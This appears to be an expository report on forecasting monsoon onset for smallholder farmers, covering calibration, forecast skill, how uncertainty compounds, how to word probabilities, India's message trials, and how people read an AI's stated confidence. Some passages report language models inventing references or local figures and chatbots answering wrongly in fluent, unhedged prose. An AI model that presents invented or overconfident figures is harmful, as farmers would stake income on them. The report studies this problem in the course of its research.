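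A forecaster can correct this from the model's record. If the onset came on only 57% of the past occasions when the model gave 80%, the advisor should say 57%. There are rarely enough past cases at each level to do this by counting, so forecasters fit a curve through all of them. One common method, Platt scaling, can take this form:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × ln(r / (1 − r))

where r is the raw probability, p is the corrected one, and the past record determines a and b. With illustrative values of −0.4 for a and 0.5 for b, a raw 95% becomes 75%, 80% becomes 57%, and 30% stays at about 30%.

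This correction makes the probabilities match how often events happen but adds no new information about the weather. Even with it, NeuralGCM outperformed the updated base rate only for the first week or two. The blend doesn't need a separate correction, because the regression that sets its weights also calibrates the result.

### Beating what the farmer already knows

Some farmers will combine a forecast with their own knowledge, and others will simply adopt the number they are given. Aitken and colleagues prove (Proposition 2) that a farmer who adopts the number will be no worse off on average if the forecast is calibrated and already includes whatever the farmer assumes the forecaster knows. The farmer can gain from it only if it also contains something new.

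The 18°N example shows why calibration isn't enough. Suppose an advisor tells farmers every 26 June that there is a 9% chance of the onset coming in the next week. Over many years this is perfectly calibrated, because the onset falls in that week in 9% of years. But in a year when the rains are late, the true chance is 42%. A farmer who would book a tractor when the chance is above 25% will book too late if he trusts the advisor. He would do better to ignore the advice and go by whether the rains have started.

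Aitken and colleagues argue that nobody should send out a forecast that can't beat the updated base rate. Beating the plain base rate is easier but proves less, because the plain rate ignores whether the rains have been seen to begin. By late June in a dry year, it implies a 79% chance that the rains have already begun near 18°N, even though farmers there can see that they haven't.

No forecaster can include everything that farmers know. One farmer may have heard from a cousin that it is raining two districts to the south, and another may have dug into the soil and found it damp. A text message sent to millions has to rely on public records, but an AI advisor can ask whether the rains have started on the farm before it gives a probability. The proof also assumes that farmers understand the probability and that one farmer's choice doesn't affect another's income. The second assumption may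 fail if a forecast leads farmers across a district to look for tractors in the same week.

### Skill by lead time

Aitken and colleagues measured skill mainly with the Brier score, the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. The table shows how much the blend reduced the score.

| Forecasts tested | Compared with | Reduction in Brier score |
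|---|---|---|
| One week ahead, 2000–2024 | Updated base rate | About 15% |
| One week ahead, 2000–2024 | Plain base rate | About 25% |
| Up to four weeks ahead, 2000–2024 | Plain base rate | 5–10% |
| Up to four weeks ahead, 2025 | Plain base rate | About 20% |

The paper's discussion gives 30% for the second figure, but 25% fits its other results better. The advantage over the updated base rate shrank as lead time grew but lasted for all four weeks. In the 1965–1978 seasons, the advantage was smaller and lasted for three weeks.

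A 15% reduction is modest but useful. Suppose the updated base rate is 42% every time a farmer asks. A calibrated forecaster could achieve a reduction of about 15% by saying 61% half the time and 23% the other half. A farmer with a threshold of 30% would then act only half the time instead of always. With a reduction of 3%, the two figures would be about 50% and 34%, both above the threshold, so this farmer would still always act.

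In 2025, the monsoon reached Kerala on 24 May, eight days early, and news coverage pointed to an early season. Five days later it stopped moving north for more than two weeks. Masiwal and colleagues show that both AI models, starting from conditions on 20 May, had predicted heavy rain in the south followed by almost three dry weeks across much of central India. Farmers received no other guidance about the pause, according to the Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025). The programme cost about 2.7 US cents per farmer, including generating the forecasts, testing the messages and sending them.

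The 20% figure for 2025 needs care, though. The blend was about as accurate that year as in a normal one, and its advantage grew because the plain base rate did badly. The pause also affected many areas at once, so predicting it is closer to one successful forecast than to dozens. The 25 seasons from 2000 to 2024 are better evidence, although the AI models had trained on weather from most of those years.

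The results also apply only to the areas in the programme. Its organisers left out places where dry spells often follow the first rains, and places where onset dates vary widely within a single square. This was sensible, but farmers in places with frequent dry spells after the first rains face the greatest risk of a false onset. An advisor shouldn't assume the forecasts would work equally well for them.

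### Three sources of doubt

Even a well-calibrated onset forecast covers only part of what a farmer is unsure about. When an advisor says it is "fairly sure" that sowing now will work, the doubt could come from three places:

- *The weather.* Nobody knows whether the rain will continue. A later forecast may reduce this doubt, so the farmer may gain by waiting.
- *The crop's response.* Even if the rainfall were known exactly, the same dry week could kill one field of seedlings and merely slow the growth of another. Local trials help with this, and so does sowing a small plot first, but a better weather forecast doesn't.
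- *Gaps in what the advisor knows.* It may lack the right crop guidance for the district, or the farmer may not have mentioned the soil type or a well. It can often fill such a gap by looking something up or asking a question.

If the advisor merges these into a single figure, the farmer can't tell what to do about it. Suppose that seedlings sown this week have a 5% chance of dying on farms with irrigation and a 35% chance on farms without it, and that a third of farms in the district have irrigation. An advisor that doesn't know which kind of farm it is dealing with could work out an average:

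(1/3) × 5% + (2/3) × 35% = 25%

That probability is correct for the district as a whole but wrong for every farm in it. An AI advisor that applied the 30% threshold from the sowing example would tell every farmer to sow, although two in three should wait. If it had asked each farmer one question about irrigation, it would have given them all the right answer.

For a similar reason, Aitken and colleagues chose to send farmers a weather probability and leave the decision to them. An advisor that can ask about the farm may also estimate the chance of losing the crop, but it should report the chance of a dry spell separately. Otherwise a farmer who knows his soil holds water well can't adjust the crop estimate to account for it.

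### How a confident forecast becomes a weak yield prediction

Farmers often want to know what they will harvest, and each step from rain to harvest adds doubt. Suppose there is an 85% chance that the rains continue after sowing. If they do, there is a 65% chance of enough rain at flowering. If both happen, there is a 70% chance that the crop reaches the yield the farmer is hoping for, given the soil, pests and weeds. The chance of all three is:

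0.85 × 0.65 × 0.70 ≈ 39%

The advisor started with a reassuring forecast, but the chance of a good harvest came out below 50%. Each figure in the calculation has to be the chance of that step *given* that the earlier ones went well. If wet Junes tend to come with wet Augusts, multiplying their separate long-run chances would give too low a result. The calculation also has to include other routes to a good harvest. If there is a 15% chance that the rains fail after sowing, and a second sowing would then have a 20% chance of reaching the same yield, that adds 0.15 × 0.20, or 3 percentage points.

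The 70% is probably the least certain of the three figures because it depends on a field the advisor has never seen. If it could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, the final answer lies between 28% and 50%. An advisor that says only "39%" presents a guess about the field as if it were as reliable as the weather forecast.

Amounts behave in the same way. Suppose an advisor predicts yield by multiplying expected rainfall by the crop's usual response to rain and then by an adjustment for soil and management. If the typical errors in these are 10%, 25% and 20%, and they are independent, the error in the yield is roughly:

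√(0.10² + 0.25² + 0.20²) ≈ 34%

A perfect rainfall forecast would reduce this only to 32%. So an advisor with an excellent weather model may still be unable to predict yield well, and would do more good by learning about the field.

### Why the probability should come from a forecast tool

A language model's training data contains nothing about this week's weather, so the most the model could provide from training is a base rate. It is doubtful that it can provide even that for a small place. *Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that nobody had previously tested systematically whether these models can reproduce local climate figures, such as the average July temperature at given coordinates. How often a ten-day dry spell follows the first rains in one Indian district is much more obscure than an average temperature.

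Models tend to do worst on obscure facts. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that, across 38 language models, recall of scholarly references was more accurate in larger models and for topics that appeared more often in the training data. For the rarest topics, the models invented formulaic references. Rainfall statistics may not follow exactly the same pattern, but a little-documented district is a risky subject for any model answering from memory. The mistake would be hard to spot, because an invented "30%" looks just like a measured one. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) lists planting times among the things language models can get believably wrong.

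The language model is better used to work out what the farmer is asking and to request the right data. Kissan-Dost, the Pakistani advisor, already does this. Ali and colleagues describe one component that reads each message and lists the data needed to answer it, such as recent soil moisture and a two-day forecast, and another that adds the farmer's crop, location and recent conversations. For a question about sowing, the system should instead request the chance of onset in each of the next four weeks, or of a dry spell after rain that has already fallen. India's 2026 block-level forecasts could supply the onset odds, since Mukherjee reports that the agriculture ministry is sharing them through programming interfaces, which let other software request the data.

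Along with the probability, the tool should give the advisor the exact definition of the event, the area and dates it covers, when the forecast was issued, the base rate, and how well such forecasts have done at that lead time. The advisor should then pass on the probability unchanged. A language model that receives the 42% from the 18°N example might adjust it because the rains are late, but the 42% already reflects the late rains, so the model would be counting the same evidence twice.

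Fetching data takes time, and Collis and colleagues found that delays were a particular problem for voice-based advisors. But onset forecasts change only once a week, so an advisor can store them in advance and answer immediately.

### When no forecast has skill

For many questions, the forecast tool will have nothing better than the base rate. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) notes that AI models built for ordinary weather forecasting often do worse than the base rate after about ten days. In autumn 2025, the European Centre ran a live contest to forecast global weather three and four weeks ahead. Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*, report that rainfall forecasts from all six national and international weather centres were worse than the base rate, even after routine corrections. Their winning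 system, which learns from a model's past errors, scored only 0.06 to 0.07 on a scale where 0 equals the base rate and 1 is perfect.

*AIFS-SUBS* (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026) explains why this range is so difficult. The atmosphere loses most traces of its starting state within two or three weeks, while slower influences, such as ocean temperatures, have their clearest effect over whole seasons. Forecasts at this range are skillful only occasionally, for example when a large pulse of tropical storms is moving slowly eastward around the globe. An advisor therefore can't assume that a three-week forecast is always useless, or that one good forecast means the next will be good too.

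Skill also depends on the event. Forecasts of rain on a particular day three weeks ahead are nearly worthless, yet some ensembles can forecast the onset at that range. Masiwal and colleagues point out that an onset is a regional shift in winds and rain, and that their definition averages rainfall over five days. An advisor should check how well each forecast has predicted the event the farmer asked about, at that place and lead time, and discard any that has done worse than the base rate.

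An AI advisor can still give a useful answer when no reliable forecast is available. Suppose a farmer asks in late June whether the third week of August will be dry, and that week has been dry in 6 of the last 20 years. The advisor should give those odds and explain that no forecast can yet improve on them for this year. It shouldn't say "50-50", because not having a forecast doesn't make both outcomes equally likely, or "a normal August", because that would hide the 30% risk of a dry week.

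The advisor should also say when a better forecast will be available, which here is early August. If the farmer can put off the decision until then, it may be worth waiting. If the farmer has to choose a variety this week, the choice has to be based on the 30%, because no useful forecast of that August week will arrive in time.

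## Wording a probability so that farmers understand it

A farmer may misunderstand even a sound estimate. They may think "a 25% chance of a false onset" refers to a different event, or take "possible" to mean anything from remote to probable. Researchers have tested many wordings, but mostly on students, patients and the general public in rich countries, and rarely on farmers.

### Evidence that people can use probabilities

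Ripberger, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities*, reviewed 327 studies of messages that contain probabilities. They first searched three databases of weather and climate research and found 725 papers, of which 29 met their criteria. Earlier reviews added 37 more. They found most of the rest by following citations, which brought in studies from medicine and other fields.

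In nearly all the studies that made the comparison, people who saw a simple probability made better decisions, trusted the forecast more or understood it better than people who saw a forecast that names one outcome. *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* (2022), the journal version of the review, adds that this depends on forecasters presenting the information carefully.

The evidence on how to present a probability is weaker. Two researchers scored each study in the review on how well its results would apply to the public, how firmly it established cause and effect, and how close its subject was to weather. Studies of words and phrases generally scored low on all three. Experiments with numbers were better at establishing cause and effect, but their participants seldom resembled the American public, let alone smallholders in Bihar. Few studies compared different kinds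 of people. The review also left out most qualitative research, and research with farmers is often qualitative.

One of the main experiments, on frost, compared forecasts with and without probabilities. *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) reports it, and *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the details. In a computer game, 304 students managed a road company through 120 winter nights. Each night they saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and chose whether to salt the roads for $1,000 or risk a $6,000 penalty if it froze. By the cost-loss rule, they should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was above about 17% (1,000 / 6,000). Students who played well earned a few dollars in cash.

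| What students saw besides the temperature | Average cost above the best possible, per night | Trust in the forecasts (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 | 2.1 |
| A recommendation to salt or not | $293 | 2.2 |
| Chance of freezing as a percentage | $223 | 2.6 |
| Chance of freezing as "days like this" out of 100 | $205 | 2.8 |

Percentages and counts worked about equally well, and the gap between them could easily be due to chance. The table covers only students who saw the more accurate forecasts first. The advantage of probabilities disappeared among students who saw a run of inaccurate forecasts first.

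Probabilities helped the students tell risky nights from safe ones, but didn't show them how high the risk had to be before they should salt. Only 2 of the 155 students who saw probabilities mentioned weighing the cost of salt against the penalty. Those who described a cut-off put it at about 31%, or 27 days in 100, on average. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, salting was worthwhile, yet students who saw probabilities salted less often than those who didn't. A farmer who understands "20%" may likewise need help working out the probability at which to act.

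The students also made 120 decisions in the game and saw the result of each. A farmer who sows once a year gets no such practice. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary people can use a probability, but weak evidence about how well a farmer would use one at sowing time.

### What "a 30% chance of rain" refers to

For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what that forecast means. Meteorologists mean that it rains on 3 in 10 days like tomorrow. New York was the only city where a majority chose that answer. In the European cities, the most common answer was that it would rain 30% of the time, followed by rain over 30% of the area.

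These mistakes can change what a farmer does. A farmer who expects rain for 30% of the day is certain of about seven hours of rain, and so will put off spraying when a 30% risk of rain wouldn't justify the delay. Murphy and colleagues had already identified the cause in 1980. People understood the "30%" but were unsure which event it described.

Juanchich and Sirota argued in 2018 that the standard answer is simply clumsy. When they offered "30% of simulations predict rain", the vast majority of people chose correctly. An AI advisor should be careful with this wording because it is often untrue. In the earlier example of an overconfident ensemble, 80% of the runs predicted an onset but the calibrated probability was 57%, so the advisor could accurately say "in 57 of 100 seasons with a forecast like this" but not "57% of simulations".

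The words "like this" also need explaining, because they specify the reference class. In the 18°N example, an advisor that gives 42% instead of the usual 9% should add "in years when the rains are this late". Otherwise a farmer who knows the usual dates may think the 42% is a mistake.

In *Probability of... What, Exactly?*, Klockow-McClain (2019) describes American forecasters' need for a common language about what a probability refers to. A message that gives a farmer a probability should name the event, the place and the dates it covers.

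The word "monsoon" is ambiguous in a forecast. *Forecast Issued* (2025), the documentation for India's 2025 forecasts, reports that the nationally declared arrival in Kerala influences when farmers elsewhere plant. But Aitken and colleagues note that the Kerala date has little correlation with the start of the rains in the rest of the country. A farmer in Madhya Pradesh who receives "40% chance of monsoon onset" could think it refers to Kerala. "Steady rain starting in your area" is harder to misread.

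The place named should match the area the forecast covers. If a probability describes a square 200 km across, "in your part of the state" is accurate, but "in your village" is too specific. Dates also need care because people tend to think an event is more likely near the end of a forecast period. Ripberger and colleagues cite two studies that found this among experts as well as the public. A farmer told that rain should come "within seven days" may assume there are still five or six days to prepare the field. Saying "It could start on any day from 27 June to 3 July" discourages that assumption.

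### Numbers beside words

Many forecasters prefer words to numbers. Cross, Lenhardt and Ripberger examined tweets from US weather offices and found that bare expressions of chance were 48 times as common as qualified ones such as "very low", though readers agreed less about what the bare expressions meant. The US National Academies report that people take "slight chance", "chance" and "likely" to cover a wide range of probabilities.

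*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested how people in 24 countries, reading in 17 languages, understood probability terms in sentences from the United Nations' climate panel. The panel defines each term numerically, so "very unlikely" means less than 10%. Readers placed the terms closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their interpretations moved closer to the intended ones when the sentence included the numerical range.

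A farmer who holds off sowing when the risk is above 30% will wait needlessly if they read "unlikely" as 35% when the advisor means 10%. The advisor has to put the number in the same sentence as the word, because people rarely consult a separate table of definitions. Ripberger and colleagues recommend putting the number first, or using it alone, when understanding matters most, as in "a 20% to 30% chance of thunderstorms" rather than "thunderstorms are possible".

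Some ordinary words are particularly misleading. Teigen and colleagues found that people often use "improbable" for events with about a 1% chance, although an expert may mean 10% or 20%. They also found that people asked what "can" happen think of the most extreme outcome, while people asked what "will" happen think of a likely one. An advisor that says "You can lose the whole crop" therefore draws attention to the worst case without giving its probability.

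In studies cited by Ripberger and colleagues, people were also more likely to interpret a probability to fit what they already believed when it was given in words rather than numbers. Much of this research concerned political subjects such as climate change, but a farmer who has already paid for a tractor has a reason to hear "some risk of a dry spell" as a small risk.

If the advisor has no sound basis for a number, it can at least describe the chance as low, medium or high, which leaves less room for interpretation than "there is a chance".

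### Why the same word sounds likelier when the outcome is worse

People tend to read a phrase as a higher probability when it describes something severe. Ripberger and colleagues give the example of "slight chance", which the same person might take to mean 1–5% for rain showers and 10–15% for a hurricane.

One explanation is that listeners suspect a speaker of softening bad news, as Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) found. A patient told that a serious illness is "possible" may conclude that the doctor thinks it is probable and is being tactful. Another explanation is that people lean towards a higher probability because underestimating the chance of a disaster is usually worse than overestimating it.

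The cost-loss rule already includes the size of the loss in the action threshold, so a farmer who also interprets a probability as higher because the loss would be large counts the loss twice. Suppose an advisor calls a 15% chance of a false onset "a slight risk". In the earlier sowing example, the household with $200 should sow, because its threshold is 18%. But if it interprets "a slight risk" as 20% because a failed sowing would be a disaster, it will hold off and give up $30 of expected income. The household with $2,000 would still sow after the same misreading, because its threshold is 29%.

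Stating "15%" makes the severity effect less likely but doesn't rule it out. Windschitl and Weber found in 1999 that context still affected how people judged a risk when they had a precise number. The severity effect is also among the less well-studied topics in the review, and its size for a dry spell or a crop disease is unknown. An advisor can reduce the effect by giving the chance of a dry spell in one sentence and the likely damage in another.

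### Both outcomes, ranges and counts

"A 25% chance of a long dry spell" and "a 75% chance of no long dry spell" are the same forecast, but they draw attention to different outcomes. People who see only the 25% tend to think about the dry spell and become more cautious. The larger number can also make the forecast seem more accurate, an effect seen in several experiments with forecasts such as a 70% chance of sun and a 30% chance of rain. Giving both numbers adds only a few words and avoids pushing the farmer either way.

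Giving the chances of all the outcomes together also helps when there are more than two, because people who estimate each chance separately often end up with a total above 100%. With two outcomes, as in the late season near 18°N, an advisor could show that the numbers account for every year by writing, "In 100 years like this, the rains start next week in about 42 and later in about 58."

A range such as "a 20% to 30% chance" expresses doubt about the probability itself. Ripberger and colleagues recommend ranges when a single figure isn't available or appropriate. But many people don't know whether the values inside a range are equally likely, and some take a wider range as a sign of greater danger. If a forecast is well calibrated, "about 25%" is usually enough. A range is worth the extra complexity when it includes the farmer's threshold for acting, because the doubt could then change the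 decision.

"The rains will start between 8 and 16 June" is a range forecast. In *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users*, Savelli and Joslyn (2013) studied temperature ranges that had an 80% chance of containing the true value. The ranges gave people a better idea of what to expect than a single temperature did. When the range was shown as a graphic, some people mistook its two ends for the night's low and the day's high, but this mistake was rare when the range was given in words. An onset forecast should therefore give the range in words and state how often it holds: "In 8 years out of 10 like this one, the rains start between 8 and 16 June."

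Ripberger and colleagues prefer percentages to counts, because some people find fractions confusing. They admit the evidence is mixed, and counts did at least as well in the frost experiment. A count has the advantage of naming the reference class, as in "25 out of 100 seasons like this".

Their advice to write "1 in 5" instead of "20 in 100" is more doubtful. Their own review describes a study in which pregnant women judged a risk to be higher when it was expressed as "1 in" some number, although they understood it no better. Changing the second number also makes risks hard to compare. A farmer choosing between two sowing dates can see at once that 25 in 100 is more than 20 in 100, but has to think about whether 1 in 4 is more than 1 in 5.

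### Pictures

A picture can help with text or WhatsApp messages. In an icon array, the sender draws 100 small symbols and colours 25 of them to show a 25% chance, so the reader sees both the number and the proportion. Ripberger and colleagues found many studies in favour of icon arrays. Craig, Taylor and colleagues did too in *Communicating uncertain climate futures*, which summarises 17 earlier reviews, mostly on health.

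Craig and colleagues list bar charts among the formats that improve understanding, while Ripberger and colleagues advise against them. They may disagree partly because they had different charts in mind. A bar that shows one proportion is simple, but one of the studies behind the warning concerned bars with error margins, which are much harder to read. To show a single probability, an advisor can use an icon array instead of a bar chart.

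Users' preferences are a poor guide to which display of a probability works. Fundel, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *Promoting the use of probabilistic weather forecasts through a dialogue between scientists*, note that users don't always prefer the format they understand best, or use the one they say they prefer. When the researchers introduced probability forecasts to German emergency managers, they therefore offered five displays and recorded which ones the managers opened at work.

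### Why "forecasts are never certain" doesn't help

Many advisors protect themselves with a general disclaimer, such as "weather is unpredictable and this forecast may be wrong". If an advisor adds this to every answer, farmers get the same warning whether the chance of a dry spell is 5% or 60%, so it can't help them decide whether to sow.

Most people also already know that forecasts can be wrong. In the frost experiment, students who saw only a forecast temperature had no information about its accuracy. Yet the cut-off they most often reported for salting was 34°F, two degrees above freezing, which suggests that they were allowing for errors in the forecast.

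A disclaimer can damage trust. Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019), in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, showed Americans predictions of sea-level rise. People trusted the scientists more when the prediction included a best and a worst case. That gain disappeared when people also read that unpredictable storm surges made it impossible to measure the full effects. Readers can use a range to judge how wrong the forecast could be, but they may see no reason to listen if they are told that nobody can know. The study was about the distant future, so it is only indirect evidence about how people respond to forecasts of next week's rain.

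An advisor should name the particular doubt so that the farmer has something to act on, for example, "I don't know whether your soil holds water, and on sandy soil seedlings die sooner." Lammers, Ferrari and colleagues, in *Theories of Uncertainty Communication*, examined 413 experiments and found relatively few on risks that nobody can put a number on, so advisors have less research to guide them in those cases.

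### Voice calls, low numeracy and translation

Many farmers listen to advice instead of reading it. They can't look back at a number they missed, and they may hang up before the end, so a voice message should start with the main probability and cover only one event. Small words such as "no" are easy to miss on a bad line, so "75 seasons have no long dry spell" should be accompanied by "25 seasons have a long dry spell."

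Low numeracy makes probabilities harder to use, but it isn't a good reason to leave them out. In *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, Grounds (2016) asked whether everyone benefits equally from probability forecasts. In results published with Joslyn in 2018, people made better decisions with probabilities unless their numeracy was extremely low, and no group made worse ones. The participants were Americans doing the road-salting task. A farmer who never went to school may be used to calculating prices and seed quantities but not percentages, which is a reason to try counts.

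Translation can change how likely an event sounds. The Hindi word *sambhavna* can mean possibility, chance or probability, so "rain is likely" may reach the farmer as "rain is possible". Numbers translate more reliably. An advisor that translates automatically should keep the probability, dates and place as fixed values and check that they appear unchanged in the translated message. Translating the message back into the original language can show whether the description of the event has changed too.

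### How India tested its messages

India's 2025 onset programme had to solve these problems on a very large scale. Precision Development, a non-profit that designs phone-based advice for farmers, led the work on the messages, starting with a pilot in 2024. According to its *Scaling Insights*, farmers in the pilot's focus groups and phone surveys asked for precise onset dates, information about how accurate past forecasts had been, and short, simple messages.

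These wishes conflict, because nobody can predict a precise onset date weeks ahead and be right very often. The 2024 forecasts came about 40 days in advance and gave a nine-day range. Precision Development's *Scaling farmers' access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* reports that 90% of the farmers surveyed found the information useful for planting decisions. That figure doesn't measure how many knew the rains could start outside the nine days.

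In 2025 the messages gave probabilities. Aitken and colleagues warn that understanding depends on phrasing, so such messages need careful testing. Precision Development (2025) tested several rounds of messages with farmers. The Innovation Commission reports that the team used focus groups and A/B tests, which compare the results of sending different versions to randomly chosen groups. The commission credits this work with improving the messages but does not report how many farmers understood each version.

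The state of Odisha added recorded voice calls. Its system couldn't call everyone, so the state chose 57 blocks at random to receive calls as well as texts, while farmers in 61 others received texts alone. Precision Development's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a survey of 1,007 farmers in the blocks that received calls and 1,051 in the text-only blocks. The trial's registration, *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)* (Harigaya, 2025), lists outcomes that include how much of each call farmers listened to and whether they understood the probabilities. The trial can show whether calls add anything to texts, but not which wording is best, because it didn't vary the wording at random.

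An earlier trial in Maharashtra suggests why short messages matter. Farmers there received weather forecasts by text but didn't change what they did. The Innovation Commission says they may have overlooked the forecasts, which arrived among as many as a hundred messages a month about prices, weather and crops.

### Rewriting a planting message

Suppose steady rain has just begun in a farmer's block. The forecast tool gives a 25% chance of a false onset, with the ten-day dry spell falling at some point between 16 June and 15 July. The farmer asks whether the rains will last, and the advisor drafts this reply:

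"Rains have begun. A dry spell is possible, so sow with caution. Forecasts are never certain."

1. Replace "possible" with the number: "There is a 25% chance of a dry spell." Farmers with thresholds of 18% and 29% should make different choices here, and "possible" doesn't let them.

2. Name the event: "There is a 25% chance of ten days in a row with almost no rain." To some farmers a dry spell is three days without rain, which is far more common and does less harm.

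3. Add the place and dates: "in your block, at some point between 16 June and 15 July". Without them, a farmer might apply the 25% to the next few days only, or to the whole season.

4. Give the reference class and both outcomes: "In 100 seasons with a start and a forecast like this, about 25 have such a dry spell and 75 do not." The farmer can now see that the 25% doesn't mean a quarter of the month or a quarter of the district.

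5. Delete "sow with caution". A farmer can sow or wait, and this phrase doesn't recommend either.

6. Replace the disclaimer with the date of the next forecast: "There will be a new forecast on Wednesday." This tells the farmer when waiting could bring better information.

The result is:

"Rain has started in your block. There is a 25% chance of ten days in a row with almost no rain at some point between 16 June and 15 July. In 100 seasons with a start and a forecast like this, about 25 have such a dry spell and 75 do not. There will be a new forecast on Wednesday."

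This version is three times as long as the draft. It suits WhatsApp, but as a text message it would take two parts in English and more in Hindi, since a single text holds 160 Latin characters but only 70 in Hindi script. If the advisor has to shorten it, it can cut the opening sentence first, because the farmer can see the rain. It can cut the explanation of the 25% next, but that brings back the risk that the farmer will misread the figure.

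On a voice call, the advisor could give the count first and leave out the percentage: "After a start like this, 25 seasons in 100 have ten days in a row with almost no rain. The other 75 do not. This is for your block, up to 15 July. Shall I repeat that?"

An AI advisor can also check whether the farmer has understood, which a recorded call can't do. It might ask, "What would you tell your neighbour about the rain?" If the farmer answers that it will be dry for 25 days, the advisor can correct the mistake before the farmer decides whether to sow.

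## How people respond when an AI states its confidence

Students in the frost experiment saw only a few figures. An AI advisor gives such figures in a conversation, where the fluent sentences around them affect how much people believe them. Weather studies also test whether people can use the chance of an event, while most studies of AI confidence test whether people can tell when an answer is wrong.

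Findings about forecasts may therefore not fully carry over. The newer experiments are also limited, because most participants were not farmers and most tasks had low stakes, such as trivia questions answered online for a small payment. These experiments are better evidence of how people read an AI's messages than of what a farmer would do with a season's income at risk.

### Fluent answers sound certain

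*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) points out that people normally judge a claim partly by its source. A chatbot's user has little besides the text to go on, and often knows too little about the subject to judge the text. The paper cites a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, but used phrases such as "it's possible" in only 7.5% of its answers. Models have improved since then, but users still can't tell from fluent prose whether an answer is right.

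An AI's answer can sound confident even when it doesn't state a confidence level. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed people hard geography questions with the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on emphatic replies about 65% of the time, and people tend to rely on plain statements even more. If the same holds for weather, "It will rain on Tuesday" could be more persuasive than "I'm certain it will rain on Tuesday".

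*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of a model's uncertainty reaches the reader. In the study, 301 American participants read answers from three language models and estimated the chance that each was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which users don't normally see and which was calculated from the probabilities the models gave to possible answers.

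When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. Readers' confidence was higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right.

Longer answers increased people's confidence without making them better at spotting mistakes. In a second experiment, the long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest replies had about nine. An advisor that adds a paragraph about El Niño to a sowing forecast may therefore make farmers more confident in the forecast without helping them judge whether it is right.

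One study tested replies that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", then looked only at those where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. With these replies, readers estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Most of them lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A farmer who hears that a sowing date is doubtful has the same problem unless the advisor also offers a way to find out more.

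### Percentages, labels and phrases compared

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, compared several formats in an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. Some saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. The researchers added one of the following to the answer, or nothing at all:

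- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- a label for high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent speech bubble
- icons for the answer's sources
- source icons with a sentence, such as one saying that plant experts agree or one advising the user to double-check

Participants rated high-confidence answers as only slightly more accurate than low-confidence ones, averaging 3.77 and 3.62 on a five-point scale. They thought even the low-confidence answers were more accurate than not. They trusted answers slightly more when confidence was given as a label rather than a percentage, by 0.13 standard deviations. Once they learned whether the answer was right, the format made no measurable difference to their trust.

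The experiment measures how strongly people react to each format, which is only part of what an advisor's designer needs to know. Participants saw high and low confidence with both right and wrong answers, so the signals couldn't help them find the mistakes. Their greater trust in labels therefore doesn't mean that labels work better.

People may react weakly partly because they disagree about what the number means. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight young AI users, some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer. Eight interviews are too few to show how common each reading is, but people are similarly confused about what "a 30% chance of rain" means.

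With enough practice, people can learn how much to trust an AI's stated confidence. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge whether an AI was right about which colour of dot was most common on a screen. The colours were equally common, so participants could judge only by the AI's stated confidence. Those who saw an overconfident AI improved from 55% correct in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. When the AI was more likely to be wrong at higher confidence, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern.

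The participants played 50 rounds in a few minutes, saw each result immediately, and earned a cent for every correct judgement. Farmers who sow once a year can't learn to correct for an overconfident advisor this way, so designers have to calibrate the advisor before anyone uses it.

### Hedging everything alike

A hedge such as "I may be wrong" helps farmers only if it appears mostly on wrong answers. Suppose an advisor gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and farmers follow 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. If the advisor adds the hedge to every answer and both rates fall to 60%, farmers reject 4 more wrong answers, but also 16 more right ones.

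In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) used a puzzle to test how people respond when an AI states its confidence. One person described a piece, and an AI picked it from 24 similar ones and placed it on a board that the person couldn't see. The researchers showed recordings of these exchanges to 210 people in Britain and asked what they would do next, such as accept the move or undo it.

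| What participants saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges on actual mistakes | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges where the AI was unsure | 60% | 50% |
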